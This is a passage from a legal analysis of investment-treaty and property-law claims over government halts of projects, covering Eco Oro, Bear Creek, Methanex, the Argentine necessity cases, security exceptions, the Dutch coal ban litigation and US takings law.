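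The expectation of mining everywhere is the weakest part of this reasoning. The tribunal had already found that Colombia never promised not to impose a ban, and that basic checks would have revealed the risk to the company. The majority answered that the expropriation rule concerns "reasonable investment-backed expectations", a term borrowed from US law, while the fair treatment clause protects legitimate expectations. It did not explain why a risk the company should have known about rules out the first kind of expectation but not the second. Some of the encouragement came in 2015 and 2016, long after the company had signed the contract, so it could not have persuaded the company to sign. The finding about the deadline is much stronger because it does not depend on a promise. The government made the company finish a plan for an area that the government had failed to define.

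### The dissent and the environmental exception

*Partial Dissent of Professor Philippe Sands QC* argued that the majority had replaced the minimum standard with a more generous version of FET. Under a joint interpretation that Colombia and Canada issued in 2017, the investor must prove any customary rule it invokes. Sands, whom Colombia had appointed, thought Eco Oro had proved neither a rule protecting stability nor a quasi-contractual promise. In his view, general encouragement from ministers was not enough, and no evidence showed that the company had investigated the risk before relying on that encouragement. He accepted that Colombia had been slow and inconsistent, but wrote that neither the minimum standard nor the agreement offers "a right against confusion".

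His criticism of the expectations is persuasive. He is less convincing on the overall result, because he says little about why the government needed to enforce the company's deadline while missing its own.

Colombia also relied on a clause providing that nothing in the agreement prevents a state from adopting measures necessary to protect the environment. The tribunal held that the clause lets a state keep such a measure but does not excuse it from paying compensation. It reasoned that if the states had wanted to rule out compensation, they would have said so, as they did in their annex on indirect expropriation. Canada disagreed in its own submission, so both states that wrote the agreement opposed the tribunal's reading. That reading leaves the clause with little effect, since the agreement already lets a losing state pay damages instead of returning property.

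### A breach that earned no damages

In July 2024 the same tribunal awarded Eco Oro nothing. *Republic of Colombia Achieves Third Victory in Paramos Mining Ban Dispute* (2024), by Colombia's lawyers Latham & Watkins, reports that the company failed to prove it would have obtained an environmental licence if Colombia had not breached the agreement.

ICSID's *Award on Damages* (2024) records that Eco Oro also claimed to have spent 258 million dollars on the Angostura project and argued for three times its expenses. Colombia replied that at most 40 million had gone into the underground mine the company was by then planning, since much of the earlier work concerned an open-pit plan it had abandoned. Eco Oro called the award "deeply flawed", according to Cambridge International Law Journal's *Eco Oro v Colombia*. ICSID (2024) registered the company's request for rectification that August, but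 that procedure corrects errors in an award and does not reopen the case.

An applicant can therefore prove unfair treatment without a right to the final permit, but to receive compensation it may still need to prove that it would have received the permit. Rockhopper avoided this problem at first because its tribunal found that it already had a right to the concession. Companies in Eco Oro's position should collect evidence that they meet each licensing condition during the application, not in the damages phase.

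Two other Canadian miners lost cases over the same ban. Red Eagle, which claimed more than 110 million Canadian dollars, lost because it had no vested right, meaning a right already secured by law, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Red Eagle v. Colombia*. Montauk's tribunal held that the company could not legitimately expect Colombia to leave the páramos unprotected, the state's legal defence agency announced (Agencia Nacional de Defensa Jurídica del Estado, 2024).

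### Bear Creek and a decree withdrawn after protests

Peru gave Bear Creek, a Canadian company, formal authorization, which is more definite than encouragement. Peru's constitution bars foreigners from owning mines near the border unless the government grants an exception. In 2007 the government granted one through Decree 083, which let Bear Creek acquire the Santa Ana silver concessions near Bolivia.

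Local communities feared that the mine would damage their land and cultural identity, and some of their protests turned violent. In June 2011 the government tried to calm the unrest by revoking the decree, which closed the project, according to IISD's *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2018).

Bear Creek claimed under the Canada–Peru trade agreement in 2014. Peru objected that the company had broken Peruvian law when it acquired the concessions. IISD's *Canadian mining company awarded sunk costs only in compensation for Peruvian expropriation* (2017) reports that the tribunal rejected the objection because the agreement did not limit protection to lawful investments. The tribunal held that the revocation was an indirect expropriation, and did not base liability on fair and equitable treatment (FET). Expectations still mattered because the agreement listed them as a factor in identifying an indirect expropriation.

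The decree named the company and the project, so Bear Creek had a much clearer basis for its expectation than Eco Oro did. Peru also struggled to blame Bear Creek for the unrest, because officials had approved the company's dealings with the communities. A government that expects opposition should decide what it requires of the developer before it grants the permit, because a tribunal may not accept requirements first raised afterwards as a reason for revoking the permit.

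### What weakens an expectation

An investor who knows of a hazard can expect the state to respond to it. People in Colombia had known of the páramo since at least 1851. In a heavily regulated sector, a careful investor expects the rules to tighten. Glamis planned its open-pit mine while concern about such mines was growing in California, and the tribunal found that the company had received no specific assurance that the rules would stay the same.

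A warning also counts if it comes before the company invests. In December 2015 Colombia's mining agency published a brochure telling investors that the rules could change and that they should check for protected areas. A company that invested in 2016 would find that warning hard to overcome, but Eco Oro had signed its contract eight years before the brochure appeared.

Investors who buy during a political dispute take on more risk than those who invested before it began. Rockhopper bought its project when the exemption it needed was already controversial, while Bear Creek received its decree more than three years before the worst protests. But a known dispute does not excuse everything the state does afterwards. It may give an investor reason to think that a ban is possible, but not that officials will withhold the boundary or apply different rules to the same land.

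### How newer treaties narrow the claim

Quinn Emanuel counts at least 2,608 investment treaties and similar agreements in force. Many older ones simply promise fair and equitable treatment, so tribunals must decide what that means. Since 2001 the United States, Canada and Mexico have interpreted NAFTA's version as requiring no more than the customary minimum standard, and Colombia's agreement with Canada uses similar wording.

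*Eco Oro* suggests that the higher threshold protects states less than they hoped. The majority accepted it but used many of the same ideas that tribunals apply under broader clauses.

More recent agreements restrict claims based on expectations further. CETA, which the EU and Canada signed in 2016, lists the conduct that breaches FET, including denial of justice, manifest arbitrariness and abusive treatment. Under CETA, a tribunal may consider a frustrated expectation only if the state made a specific representation to induce the investment and the investor relied on it. Under the USMCA, an act does not breach the minimum standard merely because it frustrates an investor's expectations, even if the investor loses money. Under either agreement, Eco Oro would have had to rely mainly on the refused extension and the years of confusion.

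### Whether tribunals invented the doctrine

Critics say arbitrators invented the doctrine. Most older treaties promise fair treatment without mentioning expectations, and later tribunals relied on the wording of earlier ones as authority. In 2007 the annulment committee in *MTD v. Chile* wrote that a state's duties come from the treaty, not from what investors expect. The International Court of Justice said in 2018, in *Bolivia v. Chile*, that the arbitral awards do not establish a general duty under international law to honour legitimate expectations. Sands accused the *Eco Oro* majority of "judicial law-making" for the same reason.

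Defenders reply that the doctrine follows from good faith, the principle on which the *Tecmed* tribunal based its standard. A state that persuades a company to build something immovable, then breaks its promise once the money is spent, has not treated it fairly in any ordinary sense. National legal systems also protect expectations, as Colombia's does under the principle of *confianza legítima*.

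Good faith is a convincing reason to protect an investor who relied on a specific promise, but it gives little reason to treat an ordinary law as a promise. Investors know that parliaments change laws, and foreign investors have no better claim to stability than local ones. The critics' objection grows stronger the more a tribunal relies on general legislation or friendly speeches.

### Two investors in one geothermal plant

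Suppose a drilling company buys 40 per cent of a geothermal power plant in 2028. Before the purchase, the energy minister promises in a letter that the plant may run until 2050 if the earth tremors it causes stay below a set limit. The company's board records the letter in its minutes as a reason to invest. A pension fund buys another 30 per cent in 2032, after tremors have cracked walls in a nearby town and parliament has opened an inquiry. The fund has read the energy law and a speech praising geothermal power before buying. In 2033 the government closes the plant, although the tremors have stayed below the limit. Both investors are foreign and rely on the same treaty, with an old-style FET clause.

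The drilling company has a specific assurance and can prove that it relied on that assurance. Its expectation was reasonable because the minister knew about tremors and set a limit for them, and the closure defeated that expectation. The state's best answer would be new evidence that the limit was unsafe. If the letter had reserved a right to close the plant at any time, the claim would be much weaker.

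The fund could cite *Tecmed* to argue that it expected consistent treatment, but a tribunal that requires a specific commitment would probably reject this. Even a tribunal that balances both sides' interests would ask why the fund ignored the inquiry. The fund would do better to challenge how the government acted, for instance if the minister refused to hear the owners or hid the real reason for the closure. If the fund won on that ground, the state could still argue for lower damages, because the fund bought its shares after the inquiry was public and so probably paid less for them.

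## Defending a halt as regulation, emergency action or security policy

An owner who has proved a heavy loss and a broken promise can still lose if the state has a defence. The state may argue that the halt was ordinary regulation, which is called the police powers defence. If this succeeds, no expropriation took place. The state may also plead necessity, arguing that an emergency left it no choice, but this excuses a breach of the treaty only while the emergency lasts. Finally, it may rely on a treaty clause that lets it put security first. Depending on its wording, such a clause can take the halt outside the treaty's protection.

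### What police powers require

In March 1999 California ordered a ban on the petrol additive MTBE by the end of 2002, according to *The final decision in Methanex v. United States* (2005), a commentary by Howard Mann. Methanex, a Canadian company that made methanol, an ingredient of MTBE, claimed about 970 million US dollars under NAFTA, according to the tribunal's final award. It argued that the ban amounted to expropriation. In August 2005 the tribunal rejected all its claims and ordered it to pay the United States' full costs, which IISD describes as a first in a published decision.

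The Methanex tribunal held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not expropriation and requires no compensation. It made an exception where the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate in this way. Mann concludes that such regulation will almost never count as expropriation, though he had a stake in the case as lead author of IISD's brief. The exception matters more for a halted project than it did for Methanex, because the owner of a licensed plant can argue that the licence was a promise.

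In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tobacco company challenged a rule allowing only one variant of each cigarette brand and another requiring health warnings to cover 80 per cent of the front and back of the packet. According to the American Society of International Law, the tribunal required the rules to be proportionate, non-discriminatory and adopted in good faith for public welfare for police powers to apply.

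Uruguay's tobacco rules only had to be a good-faith attempt to deal with a public health problem, according to *Philip Morris Sàrl v Uruguay*, a summary in the Tobacco Control Laws litigation database. Uruguay did not have to prove that the rules had reduced smoking. The tribunal dismissed all the claims and awarded Uruguay 7 million dollars towards its costs.

The police powers defence defeats only the expropriation claim, so Colombia could win on expropriation in *Eco Oro* and still lose on fair and equitable treatment. The tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* also considered the two claims separately, and one of its three members, Gary Born, would have held the single-variant rule arbitrary.

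Neither Methanex nor Philip Morris had to close its business. Methanex could still sell methanol to other customers. Philip Morris continued to sell cigarettes in Uruguay, and IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* reports that the tribunal rejected the expropriation claim partly because the investment kept enough of its value. The owner of a power station that may never run again has lost far more, so it can argue that these rulings don't determine the outcome of its own case.

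### Whether a good purpose removes the duty to pay

A lawful expropriation requires both a public purpose and compensation, so investors argue that a good purpose does not excuse a state from paying. If it did, the duty to compensate would apply mainly to takings without a public purpose, which are unlawful anyway.

*Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000) is the usual authority for this view. Costa Rica had taken land in 1978 for a nature reserve, and the tribunal held that the environmental purpose, however worthy, did not change the duty to pay. But nobody disputed that taking the land was expropriation, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether restricting the owner's use of it would also have been expropriation.

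The investors are right that public purpose alone cannot be enough, but their argument is less persuasive against the full test in *Philip Morris*. When a halt leaves the owner with almost nothing, proportionality will probably decide the case. The state has a stronger case if the plant itself causes the danger and every similar plant must close. Its case is weaker if it singles out one project that it recently approved, particularly if the public gains a benefit that taxpayers could reasonably have paid for.

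A national court can accept that a state had the right to give an order and still require it to pay compensation. In 2023 the Danish authorities ordered the telecoms company TDC NET to remove Huawei equipment from its network on security grounds. In June 2026 a court in Copenhagen ordered the state to pay about 12 million dollars because the removal went beyond regulation (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). The court accepted that the state could give the order but held that it could not leave the company to bear the cost, according to the Russian technology site Ferra.ru (2026). TDC NET had invested in the network in good faith for years. The ruling was made under Danish law, so it does not bind an investment tribunal, but a local owner can use the same reasoning without a treaty.

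### Necessity and the Argentine crisis

Customary international law lets a state break an obligation in extreme circumstances, a defence known as necessity. According to Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, the state must prove that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that the act did not seriously impair another essential interest. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the standard text on state responsibility, adds that a state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation. National law may treat emergencies differently, as US takings law does.

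The leading cases come from Argentina's economic collapse. In the 1990s Argentina privatised its gas companies and let them calculate tariffs in dollars. In January 2002, after a run on the banks and deadly riots, the government converted the tariffs into pesos at one peso to the dollar, and the peso then lost most of its value. Several American investors brought claims under the same treaty between Argentina and the United States.

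In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected Argentina's necessity defence because it thought that the government had other options and that its own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. It awarded CMS $133.2 million. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), another tribunal accepted the defence for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, so Argentina had to pay only for losses outside that period.

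Different arbitrators do not fully explain the split. Francisco Rezek sat on both tribunals and joined both rulings. Albert Jan van den Berg accepted the defence in *LG&E* but was also on the tribunal that rejected it in *Enron v. Argentina* (2007). A committee annulled that part of the *Enron* award in 2010 because the tribunal had not decided what "only way" meant in law and had relied instead on an economist's view that Argentina had alternatives.

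The treaty caused much of the confusion because it had its own clause on measures "necessary" for public order or essential security. The *CMS* tribunal applied the strict customary test to that clause as well. An annulment committee called this an error of law in 2007 but had no power to annul the award for it. In *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2008), the tribunal read the clause by itself and asked whether Argentina had a reasonable alternative. The investor had claimed $112 million and received $2.8 million. A state should therefore plead the treaty clause separately from customary necessity, because the clause may be easier to satisfy.

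Tribunals also disagree about who bears the loss during the emergency. The International Law Commission's text leaves open whether a state that relies on necessity must compensate for material loss. The *CMS* tribunal thought Argentina would have had to pay even if the defence had succeeded, while the *LG&E* tribunal left the investor to bear the loss for the 17 months of the emergency. The *CMS* annulment committee suggested that a state owes nothing under the treaty if the treaty clause applies, because it has not breached the treaty. A state that relies only on custom has an excuse for its breach but may still owe compensation.

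An emergency may explain why the state had to act at once without explaining why one owner should bear the cost. The state must resume its obligations when the emergency ends, so necessity may cover a suspension during a crisis but is a poor basis for a permanent closure. If the state licensed the plant knowing of the danger, the owner can also argue that the state contributed to the emergency.

Lightfoot and colleagues consider necessity an unreliable defence for technology regulation because a less restrictive measure is usually available. A government citing AI risk as the emergency would face the same difficulty.

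### Who judges a threat to security

Some treaties let a state take measures that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging because the state decides whether the measure is necessary, although a tribunal may still ask whether it decided in good faith. Other clauses refer to measures that are "necessary", so the tribunal decides. Lightfoot and colleagues note that tribunals have generally read these exceptions narrowly.

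Two tribunals disagreed about India's decision to cancel a satellite spectrum agreement. In 2005 Antrix, a state-owned Indian company, agreed to lease the spectrum to Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders. In 2011 the government had the agreement annulled, saying it needed the spectrum for the armed forces but also for railways and other public services. Mauritian investors and the German company Deutsche Telekom brought separate treaty claims.

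*National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, reports that the tribunal in *Devas v. India* attributed 60 per cent of the termination to essential security interests and reduced the damages accordingly. The tribunal in *Deutsche Telekom v. India* rejected the security defence. The wording of the two treaties helps to explain the difference. India's treaty with Mauritius protected action "directed to" its essential security interests, while its treaty with Germany protected restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for them. India could satisfy the first by showing what it was trying to protect, but under the second it also had to show that it needed to annul the agreement.

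The 60 per cent figure cannot be as exact as it looks, because governments do not divide their motives into percentages. Still, a partial defence left a state with mixed motives better off than no defence. The *Devas* result differs from *Eco Oro*, where the tribunal held that an environmental exception did not excuse Colombia from paying compensation. Neither award binds later tribunals, so a government cannot assume that proving a security purpose will remove its liability.

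Tribunals may also defer to a state's view of its own security when they apply the ordinary treaty standards. In *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020), Canada had used its foreign investment law to stop an Egyptian investor from converting non-voting shares in a mobile phone business into voting shares. White & Case report that the tribunal showed significant deference to that decision, and the investor lost. However, the decision only restricted who could control the business and did not close it. In June 2025, Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to cease all operations in the country. Hikvision has challenged the order in a Canadian court and threatened a treaty claim. Such a claim would be a closer test of how much tribunals defer to a state that halts a business on security grounds.

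### Huawei's case against Sweden

In 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei from supplying 5G equipment to mobile operators, citing concerns raised by the security service. Operators also had to remove Huawei equipment from their older networks by 2025. A Swedish appeals court later upheld the 5G ban (TelecomLead, *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*). In January 2022 Huawei started an ICSID case under the treaty between China and Sweden, claiming 5.2 billion kronor (about 569 million dollars) for indirect expropriation, unfair treatment and discrimination (UNCTAD, *Sweden*).

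The tribunal refused to decide Sweden's objections separately because they overlapped with the merits of Huawei's claim (Law360, *ICSID Denies Sweden's Request To Bifurcate Huawei's 5G Ban Claim*, 2023). Unlike TC Energy, Huawei has therefore had a hearing on whether the state's decision was lawful.

Sweden argued that EU law gives member states room to decide how to protect their national security. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024), the tribunal said that international law, including the investment treaty, determines how much deference it owes Sweden, and that EU law does not. The tribunal let the European Commission file a short submission on the EU's 5G security rules, but not on how much freedom EU law leaves member states. Huawei argues that Sweden's ban was disproportionate because other EU countries took different approaches. Those approaches are useful evidence of alternatives,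 but countries can face different threats or accept different risks.

The hearing ended on 5 December 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set deadlines for the remaining submissions, the last in June 2025. In 2026, White & Case still described the case as under way, and no award is public. An award on the merits would help governments judge how much evidence they need for a security ban. It may be less relevant to owners such as TDC NET, because Huawei supplied the equipment and did not own the networks.

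### The record to make before acting

If an intelligence service warns that a foreign supplier could shut down a gas terminal remotely, the government should have a dated, written assessment of the threat, checked by people who understand the control system, before it orders the terminal to close. If the evidence is secret, the government should also prepare a version of the assessment it can show to the owner and a tribunal. White & Case warns that an investor may have a claim for unfair treatment if the state gives no public justification.

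The file should explain why a less drastic measure would not work. Replacing the control system, for example, might remove the threat without closing the terminal. If officials never considered this, the state will struggle to prove that the closure was proportionate, and will almost certainly fail to prove that it was the only way to remove the threat. Officials should also check whether locally owned terminals use the same system, since closing only the foreign-owned one could lead to a discrimination claim.

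Officials also need to search for any earlier promise to the owner, because of the exception in *Methanex*. If another ministry wants the site for housing, officials should record that motive separately and document whether security alone would have justified the closure. Without such evidence, a tribunal may have to estimate the share of each motive, as in *Devas*, or reject the defence entirely.

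The lawyers should compare the proposed order with the exact words of every treaty that might protect the owner. If the government intends to rely on an emergency, the order should set a date for reviewing the threat and conditions for reopening the terminal. A government that keeps the terminal closed after the threat has passed will need a different defence for the later losses.

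## Defending a halt by the notice it gave: the Dutch coal ban

When the Netherlands banned coal-fired power in 2019, it gave most owners years to prepare and argued that they had known of the risk before they built. It did not claim that there was an emergency. RWE and Uniper sued for compensation and lost in two Dutch courts, although two of their three plants had opened only a few years before the ban became law.

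### One ban, several dates

The act took effect on 20 December 2019. It bans the use of coal to generate electricity, starting on a date that depends on how efficiently each plant turns fuel into power. RWE's Amer plant, which opened in 1993, had to stop using coal on 1 January 2025. The more efficient plants may use it until 1 January 2030.

These newer plants include RWE's at Eemshaven, in the north, and Uniper's on the Maasvlakte, in the port of Rotterdam. They opened in 2015 and 2016 (DutchNews.nl, *RWE and Uniper lose damages claim for coal plant closure*, 2022). Uniper had spent about €1.6 billion on its plant, according to the Hague Court of Appeal (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). In 2005 the government had expected a new coal plant to last until about 2050, so the ban could shorten the working life of Uniper's plant by some 20 years.

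The act does not require any plant to close, and an owner may convert its plant to another fuel. It provides no general compensation, but the minister can pay an owner who proves that the ban burdens it disproportionately compared with other coal plant owners. Both sides agreed that Uniper did not qualify.

### The fair-balance test

RWE sued over its Amer and Eemshaven plants, and Uniper over its Maasvlakte plant. Both companies accepted that the state could ban coal and disputed only the lack of compensation. The Dutch State (2022) told the District Court that the case was about whether society must buy off polluters.

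RWE and Uniper relied on Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights and on a similar article in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (Levashova, 2023, *Climate Litigation and Responsible Business Conduct in the Dutch District Court*). Article 1 protects the property of every person and company, local or foreign, so the companies did not need an investment treaty to use it.

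Article 1 distinguishes between depriving an owner of property and controlling how the owner uses it. Either way, the state must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights, and must not place an individual and excessive burden on the owner. The state normally has to pay compensation when it deprives someone of property, but when it only controls the use, a lack of compensation is one factor in deciding whether the balance is fair.

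An owner can also argue that a measure amounts to deprivation in practice. Unlike German constitutional law, Article 1 does not require that someone else acquire the property.

### The District Court's judgment

On 30 November 2022 the Hague District Court rejected all three claims. It accepted that the ban interfered with the companies' property but considered it lawful regulation, according to IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper*. SOMO's *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper* reports that the court held the owners could have foreseen a ban if their plants did not cut emissions very significantly before 2020, and that neither modern plant had done so.

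*Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)* (Leijten and Jetten, 2022), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, quotes the court's general rule that a company must follow developments that could lead to regulation of its business. The company must be especially alert if part of the public considers that business immoral, unsafe or harmful to health or the environment. If it doesn't adapt, it bears the risk itself.

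That rule is very broad. Many lawful industries have opponents, and an owner can't tell from protests alone whether or when the state will ban its business. The judgment is easier to defend on the narrower ground that the government had repeatedly warned investors in coal. Rob Jetten, then climate minister, told parliament that the court had found payment unnecessary mainly because the ban was foreseeable and the transition period lasted more than ten years.

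The ruling came from the court's commercial chamber, not an environmental one (GAVC Law, *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase-out*, 2022), so it would be hard to dismiss as the work of activist judges.

### What Uniper could have foreseen in 2009

The Court of Appeal upheld the result on 24 June 2025. In Uniper's case, it focused on what the company knew in April 2009, when the company made its final decision to build.

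By then the government had published a series of warnings. In a 2005 energy report, it told investors that a new coal plant would have to stop emitting CO2 by about 2050, and that a decision on capturing the emissions might come within ten years of the plant's opening. In June 2007 the environment minister wrote that emissions from coal plants would eventually be incompatible with the country's climate goals, and that companies planning such plants had to allow for the cost of carbon capture in their forecasts. In October 2008 the state and the energy industry agreed to aim for large-scale capture at coal plants by 2020.

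Uniper's predecessor wrote to the city of Rotterdam in February 2008 that it expected full-scale carbon capture at the new plant to be feasible in 2020. The company built the plant so that it could add the capture equipment later, but never added it.

Uniper replied that it could have foreseen stricter rules but not a complete ban, and that the state had encouraged it to build. It had some evidence for this. In 2003 the economic affairs minister wrote that anyone considering a coal plant must be sure it could still run in fifteen years. But Uniper conceded that the state had never promised to let new plants run to the end of their lives without further regulation.

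The Court of Appeal weighed foreseeability heavily against Uniper. It held that the government did not have to name the exact measure in advance, and that Uniper should have realised the state might find another way to eliminate the emissions if carbon capture failed. The plant's permit had no end date, but this did not help Uniper because, according to the permit, the authorities expected limits on CO2 to tighten.

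A warning that a plant may have to capture its emissions is still different from a warning that it may have to stop burning coal. An investor can estimate the cost of capture equipment and decide whether the project would still be profitable, while a ban ends the income. The court's reasoning works for coal because the government had accepted new plants on the condition that they cut emissions drastically, and Uniper's plant had not done so. It would be less convincing against an owner who had met every condition the state set.

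### The weight of ten years' notice

The Court of Appeal gave the transition period only "some weight" and relied mainly on the earlier warnings to decide that a ban about 15 years after the plant opened did not require compensation. Uniper could use its plant in full until 2030, and it did not dispute that this was the latest date the state could choose and still meet its international climate obligations through the ban.

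Uniper also questioned how much the ban would achieve. Plants abroad could replace the lost electricity, and other companies in the EU's emissions trading system could use the allowances that Dutch coal plants no longer needed. The state could have cancelled those allowances but chose not to. The court accepted that these effects might reduce the benefit to some extent, but it gave the state wide discretion over climate policy.

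### Freedom to convert the plant

Uniper argued that converting the plant to biomass or hydrogen would be unprofitable, so the ban would leave it with a worthless building. A minister had said something similar during the debate on the bill: without another way to operate the plants, the act would become a closure law and, in a sense, expropriation. The Court of Appeal did not treat the remark as decisive because nothing showed that it rested on a legal assessment.

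The court applied a test that the Dutch Supreme Court had used in a 2016 case about a ban on fur farming. Under that test, a measure that ends a business is not a deprivation of property if the owner keeps any economic interest in its assets or any meaningful use for them. Uniper had to prove that it would keep neither.

That was difficult because Uniper held a lease of more than 79 years on a well-connected industrial site. It had built a large energy storage system next door and announced plans for a hydrogen plant. The state quoted Uniper's sustainability report for 2022, which said coal had no future at the company but "the facilities themselves do". Interest in such sites has continued. Jumelet (2026), in *Het bericht dat energiebedrijf Uniper onderzoekt hoe de locaties van voormalige energiecentrales*, asked the Dutch climate minister about Uniper's study of turning former power station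 sites into data centres.

Few owners of industrial land could pass this test, because a good site nearly always has some value, even if it is tiny compared with the cost of the plant. The Court of Appeal also found that Uniper would lose even if the plant had to close and the interference was therefore very serious, because the company should have foreseen the risk.

RWE had a weaker case over Amer, for which it first claimed €62 million. The plant already ran on about 80 per cent biomass when the act was passed, and on biomass alone by the time the ban applied. RWE said it would have to close Amer when the biomass subsidy ended in 2027, because only coal would then be profitable. Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025) attributed any such closure mainly to the end of the subsidy. The court rated the interference as moderate at most, because the plant dated from 1993 and its technical life ran only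 to 2033.

### Whether coal would have paid after 2030

According to BNN Bloomberg (2022), the state argued in the District Court that the plants were already losing money and that the companies wanted compensation for bad investments. If that were true, the ban might have caused the companies little or no loss.

On appeal the state predicted that burning coal would be unprofitable from 2030, but the court did not find this sufficiently proven. Uniper's plant still ran mostly on coal. Import prices for coal and futures prices for EU emission allowances had also fallen sharply since the state prepared its figures. The court therefore refused to assume that the plant would have closed without the ban. That finding would help Uniper show causation if it ever wins on liability.

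The state also accused RWE of abusing the legal process, according to a ministry note in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. RWE was claiming for losses after 2030, although it had announced that its whole group would stop generating electricity from coal by then.

RWE accepted the appeal judgments, but Uniper went to the Supreme Court. Van Doorne's *Climate Change Litigation in Nederland* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the earliest expected date for a ruling.

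### How the treaty claims ended

RWE sought €1.4 billion in its ICSID claim over the ban, alleging that the Netherlands had not given it enough time and resources to move away from coal, according to Ecolex's *RWE v. Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2026). SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that criticises such arbitrations, puts Uniper's claim at €1 billion, but BNN Bloomberg reported that Uniper had never disclosed a figure.

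RWE had its case suspended in October 2022 to wait for the German courts, which later ruled both arbitrations inadmissible. RWE could still have resumed its claim after that ruling, as SOMO noted, but withdrew it.

In 2022 Uniper needed rescuing, and the German government offered it a support package on condition that it withdraw the ICSID claim. Uniper and the Netherlands suspended the case that September until the company's shareholders had voted on the package. Jetten told parliament that Germany was keeping a promise EU states had made after the *Achmea* judgment to ensure that companies in which they held a stake withdrew such claims.

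So no tribunal decided whether ten years' notice satisfies the duty of fair and equitable treatment. Uniper told the Court of Appeal that the ban also breached the treaty, and that the breach was a sign of an unfair balance. The judges set the argument aside because Uniper had not explained how the treaty's standard differed from that of Article 1.

### When the Netherlands did pay

The Dutch government compensated Vattenfall, which had almost no time to prepare for the early closure of Hemweg, an older coal plant in Amsterdam. It also offered Onyx, the owner of another modern plant in Rotterdam, money to close that plant before 2030. Onyx was free to refuse, so the government was offering to pay it for giving up years of production that the act still allowed.

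A third case concerned a temporary cap on production. Parliament amended the coal act in July 2021, and the cap applied from the start of 2022. The government ended the cap early, and parliament approved the change in a bill recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vroegtijdige intrekking productiebeperking, wijziging delegatiegrondslag kolenfonds en drie verbeteringen uitvoering productiebeperking*. Jetten said the court cases did not affect the owners' compensation for the cap.

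| Plant or measure | Plant's age when the measure applied | Notice after the law took effect | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemweg | About 25 years | Almost none | Compensation |
| Amer | About 31 years | 5 years | None |
| Eemshaven | About 15 years | 10 years | None |
| Maasvlakte (Uniper) | About 14 years | 10 years | None |
| Onyx, voluntary closure | Under 10 years at the time of the offer | 10 years if it stayed open | Offered |
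| Production cap of 2022 | Various | Under 6 months | Compensation |

The pattern fits the idea that notice can replace compensation, but the length of the notice was not the only factor. Amer's owner received five years' notice and no compensation, largely because the plant was old and already ran on another fuel. The plants at Eemshaven and the Maasvlakte were much younger, and ten years' notice might not have been enough if the government had encouraged coal without warning investors about emissions.

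The production cap was different because it reduced output during the transition period. The Court of Appeal counted Uniper's full use of the plant until 2030 in the state's favour. If the state had limited that use without paying compensation, it would have weakened its defence of the ban.

A long notice period is also a weaker defence against a claim based on a specific promise, such as the one behind Germany's 2002 nuclear allowances. Uniper had encouragement and a permit with no end date, but no comparable promise.

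## Claiming under US takings law, including for temporary moratoria

Uniper lost in the Dutch courts largely because it should have foreseen stricter coal policy. In the United States, an owner in Uniper's position would argue that the ban had taken its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922) concerned a law that stopped a company from mining the coal it owned under a house. The Supreme Court held that a regulation is also a taking if it goes too far.

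Owners of halted projects seldom win takings claims, because most regulations leave the property with some value and a short halt leaves it with a lot. They have done better by suing on a contract or by getting a court to lift the halt.

### Where to file, and what the owner must own

An owner claiming more than $10,000 from the federal government for a taking has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington within six years. The court can award money but generally cannot lift the halt, and it cannot accept a claim while the owner has another suit over much the same facts pending elsewhere. An owner that first sues elsewhere to have the order cancelled therefore has to finish that case before claiming money, while the six years keep running. Since *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), owners can take claims against a city or county straight to an ordinary federal court.

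A claimant must show that it held property, and a permit may not count. American Pelagic, a fishing company, refitted a large ship at great expense and obtained federal permits to catch mackerel and herring. Congress then cancelled the permits and barred the ship. In 2004 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, held that the government owed nothing, because the company still had its ship and had never owned a right to fish in US waters. An offshore lease is a stronger basis for a claim, because the government sells it for a fixed term.

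A halt can be a taking even if it was illegal. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit let landlords pursue a takings claim over the federal ban on evictions during the Covid pandemic, although the Supreme Court had already found that the health agency lacked the power to impose it. But the landlords' complaint was that tenants were occupying their buildings, and it is easier to argue that such an occupation is a taking than that an order to stop work is one.

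### Physical takings

Courts first ask whether the government occupied or seized the property. If it did, it must pay, even if it held the property only briefly. In 1943 the federal government took over Pewee Coal's mine to prevent a strike and kept it for more than five months. The Supreme Court made the government pay for the operating losses it had caused (*United States v. Pewee Coal*, 1951). The rule also covers movable goods, such as the raisins that growers had to set aside for the government in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015).

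Few halts meet this test, because the government usually wants the plant to stop, not to run it.

### Total loss of use

If the government has not seized anything, the owner can try to show that the regulation left the land with no economically beneficial use. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina in 1986, and two years later the state banned building on them. The trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state must pay for a total loss of this kind, whatever the public purpose.

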